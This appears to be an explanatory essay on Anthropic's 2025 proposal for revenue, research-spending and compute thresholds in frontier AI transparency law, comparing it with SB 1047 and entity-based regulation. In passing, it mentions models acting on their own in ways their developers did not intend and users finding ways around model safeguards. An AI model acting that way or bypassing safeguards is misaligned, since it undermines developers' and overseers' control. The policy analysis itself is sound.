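# Anthropic's proposal for revenue and research-spending thresholds in frontier AI transparency rules

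## What Anthropic proposed in July 2025

On 7 July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, proposed a law that would require the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and would exempt smaller developers. Anthropic suggested that federal, state or international lawmakers could use the proposal, which it published as a blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and a two-page list of provisions, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*.

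As an example of where the line between large and small might fall, Anthropic mentioned annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. Those figures appear only in the blog post, and the two-page list contains no dollar amounts.

### The fight over state AI laws

The proposal came at the end of a dispute in Congress over whether states should be free to regulate AI. On 13 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year freeze on the enforcement of state AI laws, according to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. The freeze covered AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems", according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, at a time when states and localities had enacted or were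 considering roughly 1,000 AI bills. The House passed the tax and immigration bill that contained the freeze by 215 votes to 214. On 5 June the Senate released its own version, which made the freeze a condition of federal broadband money.

The same day, the New York Times published an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposing the freeze. The Hill reported in *Anthropic CEO* that Amodei granted that inconsistent state laws were a real worry but called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". He instead proposed a federal transparency standard that would require developers to adopt policies for testing their models, publish those policies, and disclose what they did about the results. States could pass narrow transparency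 laws in the meantime, and a national standard could later supersede them.

A compromise that would have cut the freeze to five years fell apart during an all-night session, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it entirely, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that had wanted the freeze. President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July, three days before Anthropic's post. The provision was therefore no longer pending when Anthropic published, although the chair of the House committee had promised to keep pursuing a freeze and the White House was preparing an AI action plan.

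In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, the company already expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while disclosure would gather the evidence for better rules later. Amodei also conceded that such measures were "not enough" and had "felt like all that was possible", so political feasibility also shaped the proposal.

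### How a coverage threshold works

A law of this type needs a coverage threshold, the test that decides which developers or models must follow its rules. A developer that meets the test is called a covered developer, while one that falls just short has no duties under the law. Some employment laws similarly exempt firms with only a few workers.

AI policy usually targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of companies making them in the United States at five to ten. "Most capable" is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers look for something easier to measure.

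The usual threshold is based on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used 10^26, ten times as much.

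A line of this kind, called a compute threshold, uses the amount of computation as a proxy for what a model can do, and therefore for the harm it might cause. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such thresholds as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

A company-size test depends instead on how much the developer earns or spends, whatever the properties of any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper published the same day as Anthropic's post, call such rules entity-based and suggest annual spending on AI research or compute as a possible trigger. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed computing power, revenue and expenditure as the more common kinds of threshold in regulation.

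A threshold set in dollars measures company size if it applies to a company's research budget for the year, but not if it applies to the cost of the computing power for one training run, which is a fact about a model.

### The scope clause

Anthropic wanted the rules to apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. It proposed identifying them by a combination of five thresholds. Three concern the model: computing power (the amount of calculation), computing cost (what that calculation costs), and evaluation performance (how well the model does on tests of its abilities). The other two, annual revenue and research and development (R&D), concern the company.

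Anthropic then called for "appropriate exemptions for smaller developers" and invited start-ups to comment on where the thresholds should lie. After that, it gave two examples of thresholds it had discussed internally. One was annual revenue "on the order of $100 million". The other was "R&D or capital expenditures on the order of $1 billion annually", where capital expenditure means spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Anthropic added that the thresholds should be reviewed periodically as the technology and the industry changed.

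The figures were therefore rough illustrations, but some coverage treated them as firm. PPC Land, a marketing news site, called them "the proposed thresholds for coverage" and said the framework would apply only to companies meeting "substantial financial criteria". This was wrong because Anthropic had not settled on any amount and had not replaced compute with money, since computing power is the first item on its list. If money alone decided coverage, a software company with $100 million in sales and no frontier model would have to publish a safety plan for models it does not make.

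Axios was more accurate on the day of the announcement, describing a threshold based on "things like computing power and annual revenue" and giving $100 million as an example. A week later, Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) listed all five tests correctly. It also called the framework "very light on detail", which is fair.

The proposal's largest omission is that it does not say how to combine the five tests. If a developer had to meet all five, the law would cover very few companies and would exempt a start-up with an extremely powerful model and $30 million in revenue. If meeting any one were enough, the law would cover that start-up, but also the software company with no frontier model. Anthropic's text is compatible with either rule, or with one in between, such as requiring three of the five.

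The two-page list is slightly clearer because it splits the scope into two clauses. One repeats the five-part definition, and the other exempts "start-ups and very small companies" on the basis of "either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". This suggests that the law would first use the five tests to identify frontier developers, then exempt the small ones using a financial threshold. The post gives its dollar figures directly after the sentence about exemptions, so they probably belong to the second step. But revenue and R&D appear in both steps, and Anthropic did not explain whether the same amounts would apply in both.

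The "either ... or" wording is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company loses the exemption by passing one of the two example thresholds, or that it keeps the exemption by staying under one of them. A laboratory with no product on the market that earns $20 million a year and spends $2 billion on research would be covered under the first reading but exempt under the second, despite a research budget twice the example figure. The first reading fits Anthropic's stated aim much better, but a statute would have to state it explicitly.

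Several smaller gaps would also matter to anyone drafting a bill:

- Neither document gives a compute figure, a computing cost, or the name or passing score of any evaluation.
- Anthropic did not define revenue. Total revenue would sweep in any large corporation with a minor AI business that met the other tests, whereas AI-derived revenue, the part a company earns from AI, would not.
- Capital expenditure counts in the post and is missing from the two-page list. A developer that builds its own data centres might pass $1 billion on that item alone.
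- Anthropic called for periodic review of the thresholds without naming who would carry it out, or how often.

Last Week in AI Policy attributed the lack of detail to Anthropic's wish to stay "lightweight and flexible". That partly explains why Anthropic did not fix the figures in advance, since figures go out of date and it was asking start-ups for comments. It does not really explain why the rule for combining the tests is missing, because that rule has little to do with the pace of technology. A simpler explanation may be that Anthropic was publishing a two-page outline, not a bill. Anthropic (2026) later supplied a formula: more than 10^25 training FLOP, together with either more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

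### What a covered developer would owe

The main requirement was for developers to publish a Secure Development Framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks. The framework would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harm from models that act on their own in ways their developers and users did not intend. According to the two-page list, it would also name the models it applied to, describe the planned tests and safeguards, explain how the company could change it, identify a corporate officer responsible for it, and describe how employees could raise concerns. The company would keep old versions for at least five years.

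The developer would post the framework on its website and certify there that it was complying. It would also publish a system card summarising the model's tests, their results and its safeguards with each new model or substantial new capability in an existing one. The developer could black out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, as long as it briefly identified and justified each omission.

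The companies most likely to meet the thresholds already did much of what the framework would require. Anthropic compared the framework to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and to similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Those policies were voluntary, and Anthropic wanted a law partly so that no company could withdraw its disclosures as models became more powerful.

Enforcement would rely mainly on a legal ban on "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance with the framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and companies would have 30 days to correct a violation. Anthropic did not say how large the penalties should be, and it did not propose outside audits or giving any agency the power to block a model's release.

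The ban on false statements was also meant to make existing whistleblower laws apply. Many of these laws protect employees who report a violation of law, but breaking a company's own policy is often legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy. The release may be clearly risky but legal, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. Under Anthropic's plan, the company would have publicly certified that it was following its framework. If it knew that it wasn't, the certification would be an illegal false statement, and the employee would have a violation of law to report.

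This mechanism is better at exposing lies than weak plans. The minimum standards list the topics a framework must cover but do not set a level of safety it must reach. A developer could publish undemanding rules, follow them and truthfully certify its compliance. The remedy would have to come from researchers, journalists or legislators who noticed how little the company had promised.

### The case for sparing small developers

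Anthropic explained the exemption in one sentence of the post, saying it wanted to avoid burdening "the startup ecosystem and small developers with models at low risk", by which it meant a low risk of catastrophic harm or harm to national security. More generally, it argued that regulation should not impede innovation, and that rigid government standards would do harm because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months.

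That sentence joins two different reasons. The first is the burden of writing and maintaining these documents, which is far heavier for a firm with ten employees than for one with thousands, and revenue is a sensible guide to it. The second is risk, which depends on the model, so revenue is a guide to it only while dangerous models remain too expensive for small companies to build. The California group had raised a related worry a few weeks earlier. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), it cautioned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as headcount, because they "may inadvertently ignore key players", and thought training compute might be the "most attractive option".

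Anthropic's five-part test kept compute as a criterion, which partly addresses that worry. But if a developer below the financial threshold is exempt whatever it builds, no amount of training compute would bring it under the law.

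## Tests on the model: training compute and training cost

Before Anthropic suggested thresholds based on revenue and research spending, lawmakers had mostly used thresholds based on the model itself, as in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order, which President Trump revoked on taking office, imposed reporting duties on companies whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a training-cost threshold. Anthropic wrote two letters about that bill in 2024.

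### Why lawmakers began with compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test its capabilities. This matters for a law like SB 1047, which imposed some duties before training. Heim and Koessler (2024) explained in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data. An Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed, so 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 of these chips a year. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also check the total without seeing the model or its data.

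Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how accurately a model predicts data it has not seen. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler conceded that each of these relationships is imprecise and called compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defended its use because the alternatives are harder to use early on. A developer might also adjust a model to score just below a test's limit, whereas cutting compute usually makes the model less capable.

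The third advantage is that a high compute threshold exempts most small developers without referring to their size. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final large training run and assuming a low rental price. Few universities or start-ups can spend $70 million on one model.

### The definition in SB 1047

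The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined two kinds of "covered model":

- **New models:** training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and that computing power cost more than $100 million.
- **Fine-tuned models:** the developer started with a covered model and trained it further on additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million.

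Developers had to calculate both costs at average market prices for cloud computing, excluding salaries, so a company that owned its chips gained no advantage. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning produced a "covered model derivative", whose risks the original developer had to assess, although the text oddly limited this label to fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million.

The $100 million threshold in SB 1047 applied to the cost of the computing power used to train one model, whereas the $100 million threshold in Anthropic's 2025 post applied to a company's annual revenue. A laboratory with no sales could therefore meet the bill's test by spending $150 million on a sufficiently large training run, while a company with $2 billion in sales would not meet it if its largest run cost $20 million.

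Since a new model had to pass both tests, the stricter one decided whether the law applied. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test was already slightly stricter than the compute test in 2024. They cited an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a 10^26 training run would cost less than $20 million after a little over four years and fall well outside the law. The bill would have widened the gap by raising its dollar amounts with inflation.

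The bill required a state body, the Government Operations Agency, to update the compute figures by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) missed this in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, which says the final bill had no updating mechanism except for inflation. (LawAI is the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation.) Their criticism holds for the dollar amounts, which mattered more. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 because smaller models had become dangerous, the law would have reached few or no additional models, since each would still have had to cost more than $100 million to train.

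*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports that an earlier draft, from May 2024, also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That rule would still have covered such models as more efficient training reduced the compute they needed. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores before training to know whether the law applied to them, and the final version dropped the rule.

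### Anthropic's position in 2024

Both of Anthropic's letters commented on the thresholds, and neither objected to basing them on the model. In the letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the company would support SB 1047 only if it was amended. Anthropic mainly objected to letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It accepted that companies that spend more than $100 million to train a model should have to publish a safety protocol, and considered this a reasonable burden for companies with such resources.

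Dempsey asked for two changes to the thresholds. The first would have let the Government Operations Agency raise the 10^26 and $100 million figures as evidence about risk accumulated. The second would have set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, so that fine-tuning a $1 billion model would count only above $100 million. Both changes would have kept the law focused on large companies. A power only to raise the thresholds would help if the law covered too many models, but the agency could not use it to extend the law to cheaper models that became dangerous. The final bill used the $10 million figure without the percentage and let the agency raise or lower the compute figures.

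In Anthropic's letter to Governor Newsom of 21 August 2024, Amodei wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was "not certain of this". He was concerned about the state's power to set binding rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred. He also criticised the bill's customer checks for cloud providers, its short deadlines for reporting incidents and its broad whistleblower protections.

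None of these reservations concerned the thresholds. Amodei noted that people had debated the thresholds extensively, but he thought they clearly targeted models that required "substantial development resources" and would largely exempt smaller players. Anthropic was therefore content in 2024 to rely on training cost to protect small developers, but a year later it wanted a separate exemption based on revenue or research spending.

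Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". His objection applies at least as strongly to a revenue threshold, since a small company could build such a model.

The following month, in Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, the company urged governments to act within eighteen months, which meant by about April 2026. It pointed to rapid progress in areas with potential for misuse. On a test of real software problems, for example, the best score it cited had risen from 1.96 per cent to 49 per cent in a year. Anthropic proposed three principles:

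- **Transparency:** companies should publish their safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to check that they are accurate.
- **Incentives for better safety practices:** the law should give companies a reason to adopt effective policies, because a company could otherwise publish a very weak one.
- **Simplicity and focus:** rules should be easy to understand and impose no burden unrelated to the risks.

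The post argued for regulating the base model, the general-purpose model on which companies build their products, instead of each use of it, but contained no numerical threshold. It argued that a regulator would struggle to anticipate every use, since the same model can write code, summarise documents or help with an attack. It also argued that the base model is the easiest thing to track because it requires scarce and expensive hardware, "hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs" (the chips used for AI).

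Anthropic also wanted the burden on a developer to depend on what its models could do. Tests would quickly identify models incapable of causing a catastrophe, and those models would face no further delay. But there are no results until someone runs the tests, so a law needs another way to determine who must run them. It could use the cost of the hardware for that and the test results for any further requirements, although Anthropic did not say how expensive a model should be before its developer had to test it.

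### When compute is a poor guide to danger

More efficient training weakens the link between compute and danger. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the link was too uncertain and changeable to support a fixed threshold, and that governments had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She gave examples of small models beating much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training). This comparison shows that size alone can mislead, but it is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of data can still use a lot of compute, and the comparison did not measure dangerous abilities.

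Heim and Koessler replied that efficiency improves gradually and that a developer who benefits from it is not evading the law. But gradual improvement can add up quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about two years. At the high end, that drop would take about seven months. Because the estimates are so far apart, a legislature could not sensibly write a schedule of future reductions in the compute threshold into a statute.

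A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. At the end of 2024, about 20 known models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and none exceeded 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many models that are no longer near the frontier while missing a dangerous model trained with less compute.

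Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", presents a different problem. The student acquires some of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that reusing a model in ways like this can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might match a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train from scratch. SB 1047 probably would not have covered this student, because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the covered model's own parameters, and a student is a new model. The loophole matters most when a different company trains the student, since the teacher's developer may not know about it.

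Developers can also improve a model considerably after pretraining, the large initial run that usually takes most of the compute. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning typically used about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, yet changes made after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only pretraining, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and measuring each version would be impractical. The EU's law counts later training as well. SB 1047 did not say whether to add the two stages together for a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 4 × 10^25 afterwards.

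The hardest case is inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it. Newer models can work on a problem for much longer before answering, and often answer better as a result. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggested as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well above SB 1047's compute threshold, although the model's actual training compute would be far below it.

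Ord noted that many methods of using extra inference stop helping beyond a certain point, and that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. The user also has to pay for the extra computation every time, so few people could afford 10,000 times the normal amount for routine work. But a few expensive uses might be enough for a serious cyberattack, and Ord observed that laboratories were quickly finding ways to make larger amounts of inference useful.

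Researchers disagree about whether to add inference to the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) favours including it, because a measure that leaves it out can underestimate what a model can do. Ord saw a serious difficulty in this because inference compute, unlike training compute, depends on who is using the model and for what. A developer could not know at release whether a customer would later push the model over the threshold. He suggested instead a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference, though he admitted that this would be more complicated. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that efficiency gains would erode an inference threshold too, because a given result would need less inference over time.

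### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limitations and propose a narrower use for them. Heim and Koessler wanted to use the threshold to select models for closer examination, and then use tests of those models to determine which safeguards to require. Arnold and Bernardo called compute an "excellent initial filter" and recommended pairing it with capability tests. They also argued that more training compute still improves performance at any given level of inference compute, so the models trained with the most compute remain the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

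*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that LawAI republished, gives another reason to focus on the frontier. Dangerous abilities may appear first in the most expensive models and spread to cheaper ones later. Rules that covered only the most expensive models could therefore still give governments and companies time to prepare defences.

This reply works better when the filter selects a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. Tests can show that a selected model is harmless, and its developer can then be spared further duties, but nobody has to test a model that the filter misses, so the mistake may go unnoticed. The natural remedy is a low threshold that someone updates regularly, and Anthropic moved in this direction in 2026 by adopting 10^25. Arnold and Bernardo suggested stating the law's purpose in the statute, so that an agency could adjust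 the threshold without extending the law to ordinary chatbots.

A lower threshold covers more small developers, so it is easier to justify when the duties are light. Publishing a safety plan costs much less than the annual outside audit that SB 1047 would have required. Arnold and Bernardo preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. But they suggested that lawmakers consider exempting small businesses and some start-ups, which would require a test of company size.

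## Tests on the company: revenue, research spending and capital spending

A company-size test uses figures that firms already calculate for their accounts, so lawmakers do not have to settle how to count training compute. Anthropic's 2025 post gave example amounts for annual revenue, R&D and capital expenditure. A developer can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

### What each measure counts

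Revenue is what a company earns from customers in a year, before subtracting any costs. As a threshold, it stands in for how many people the developer's products reach and for its ability to pay safety staff and lawyers. Auditors check the figure at listed companies. Private companies report it to tax authorities, but the public may never see it. Anthropic first gave outsiders a largely audited view of its finances in October 2026, when it filed for a stock-market listing. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, put Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for January to September 2026.

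Annual revenue understates the current sales of a fast-growing company. In August 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). The earlier pace was therefore about $9 billion a year, twice the company's total 2025 revenue. A smaller developer growing equally fast could end a year with sales running at $900 million a year but report only $460 million in revenue for that year, and so stay under a $500 million threshold for another year.

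Revenue is also a better measure of a developer's ability to pay than of how widely its models are used. A developer that gives away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have millions of users and very little income. Reported revenue also depends on how a developer records sales made through other companies. More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer that records the full price customers pay there will report more revenue than one that records only its own share, even if their sales are identical.

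Research spending is a proxy for the capacity to build dangerous models. It includes salaries and failed experiments as well as the final training run, and a company incurs it before it has a product to sell. Deciding what counts as research spending is difficult. The same chips can be used to train a new model one week and serve customers the next, so the company has to divide their cost between research and operations. A large technology group may also report a single R&D figure for all its businesses. Auditors would check that total, but a regulator would have to request the AI portion separately and find someone to verify it.

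Capital spending, a proxy for control of hardware, is the weakest of the three measures. Until recently, Anthropic bought most of its computing power from cloud companies, which made it an ordinary running cost. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and that accounting rules treat these leases more like investments. Its reported capital spending could therefore jump without any change in the models it was building. Much of the hardware also appears in other companies' accounts. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. A capital-spending test might cover that entity, which trains no models, and miss the laboratory using the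 chips. Anthropic left capital spending out of its June 2026 formula.

### Why duties might follow size

The case for a company-size test starts from the claim that severe risk comes mainly from a few well-funded developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which few companies can afford. But dangerous abilities may not stay expensive, and they accept that models well behind the frontier could eventually help many people make biological weapons. They concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate those models, although they suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack. They still think rules for the largest companies would be necessary, because new kinds of risk would continue to appear there first. That is plausible, but a company-size test is then only a partial defence, and it covers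 less of the risk as the technology spreads.

Supporters must also show that financial thresholds would cover the right companies. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. A developer with a research budget of $200 million could pay for several such runs and still spend only a fifth of Anthropic's $1 billion example. Adding a compute threshold, as Anthropic does, exempts big spenders that train no large models. But the developer with the $200 million budget would still be exempt, because it meets the compute threshold but not the financial one.

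The argument about compliance costs is stronger. Much of the work of writing a safety framework is the same however many customers a company has. If the required tests and documents cost $5 million a year, that would be a tenth of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but about 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn, who favours regulation, grants that large firms probably find compliance easier, as restaurant chains do with food-safety rules, but notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite those rules.

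Even if all of this is right, it doesn't justify exempting small developers from every duty, because their difficulty in paying is equally a reason to give them cheaper duties. With a full exemption, one more sale can also push a company over the threshold and bring every obligation at once. A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would have the same duties as a rival many times its size.

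### The Carnegie case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan made the fullest scholarly case for company-level rules in their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They considered the size of a training run a poor trigger for regulation, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. For example, a developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and each state could count that computation differently. A law that instead applied to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

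Their deeper objection is that some risks are not tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method from a careless laboratory, or an employee might sabotage the laboratory's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, though none would reach a compute threshold alone. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, if one could act skilfully on its own and the other could provide instructions for making a biological weapon.

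The paper compares AI companies to banks. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a drug takes years to develop and does not usually become riskier after it is made. A financial product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank behind it fails, so many financial rules apply to the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking, because users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep monitoring the model after release.

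Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Including planned spending avoids the lag in annual accounts, but a regulator would need to see internal budgets to enforce it. The definition of covered research is a bigger problem, because it depends on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broadly capable models that reason about as well as a typical person. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to describe its aims more modestly.

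A covered developer might have to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was "training, storing, or deploying", and how it had checked. Between reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase capability or risk substantially. These duties would apply to unreleased models too. In one of the paper's examples, a company uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets, and its regular reports would have to cover that model. Nobody would have to decide whether an altered system counted as a "new model", because the reports would be due either way.

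Anthropic's 2025 proposal was weaker on this point because it required a system card only when a developer deployed a model. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted developers to produce a risk report every six months that also covered internal models substantially riskier than the ones they sold. That is close to what the Carnegie paper suggested.

Anthropic's formula covers only large companies that have also done a large training run, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would generally base coverage on the company's characteristics. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research but never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP would be covered under their sample trigger but exempt under Anthropic's formula. A developer with $2 billion in AI revenue, a $400 million research budget and a model above 10^25 FLOP would be covered only under Anthropic's. Ball and Ramakrishnan called combining a compute threshold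 with company-wide duties a possible "intermediate step" towards their own approach.

They also argue that a company-size test would need updating less often, because companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. This is probably true of which companies are at the frontier, but less true of their finances, as Anthropic's recent revenue shows. A fixed dollar amount will also cover more firms as the industry grows.

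### How real developers would fare

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A laboratory that keeps to such a plan has no sales, so a test based only on revenue would exempt it whatever it built. A test that developers could meet through either revenue or research spending would cover it once its research budget passed $1 billion. It would still be exempt if it spent $600 million a year on research, which is enough for a very large training run.

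Conglomerates raise the opposite problem because their total revenue includes businesses unrelated to AI. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, wants to increase its annual cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion within five years, according to Kahn, which implies about $20 billion now. Its total revenue also includes online shopping, and even the cloud and AI figure includes ordinary services such as data storage. SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) identifies as the owner of the AI developer xAI, also earns money from rockets and satellites. Counting only AI revenue may not change whether groups this large meet a threshold, but it would for an industrial company with a small AI laboratory.

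The hardest case is a capable open-weight developer with a modest budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan name the Chinese company DeepSeek among those that reproduced the approach behind OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released its version for anyone to download. If such a developer earns less than $500 million and spends less than $1 billion on research, Anthropic's formula exempts it even if its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer cannot withdraw a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. Money is a poor measure of risk here because giving the model away increases its reach while keeping revenue low.

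### Avoidance and verification

A company might try to divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none exceeded the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. Under banking rules, for example, regulators consider whether firms are under common control, and related businesses can count as one employer under labour law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier. Their argument seems right for formal subsidiaries, but less so for a laboratory that depends on a large investor without belonging to it. If the investor supplied computing power at a discount, the laboratory's research spending would look smaller than it was. SB 1047 avoided that problem for training runs by valuing computing power at average market prices, and a research-spending test could do the same.

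A regulator could require private companies to submit their figures confidentially, but journalists and researchers could not then check which companies should be covered. Thresholds are harder to apply to foreign companies. A billion dollars pays for more research where salaries are lower, and exchange rates can move a company across a threshold even when its spending has not changed. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft federal bill leaked in October 2026 would cover frontier developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". That wording is broad, but collecting a fine from a company with no American office or assets would still be difficult.

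### The dispute over regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, such as by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. In a statement Anthropic published later that month, Amodei replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported the exemption in SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and had proposed an early version of it. Amodei had already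 told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, so the exemption was partly a response to criticism Anthropic expected.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He added that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. This overstates the exemption in SB 53, which places some lighter duties on smaller developers if they train a large enough model. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. The company's 2024 letters give that claim only limited support. In one, Anthropic asked for a power to raise the $100 million figure, and in the other it raised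 no objection to the figure.

Sacks replied that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and would hold up models for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn considered this a false choice because many regulated industries remain competitive. Sacks and Amodei were partly arguing about different policies, since Sacks was attacking approval before release, which Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not include, and Amodei was defending exemptions.

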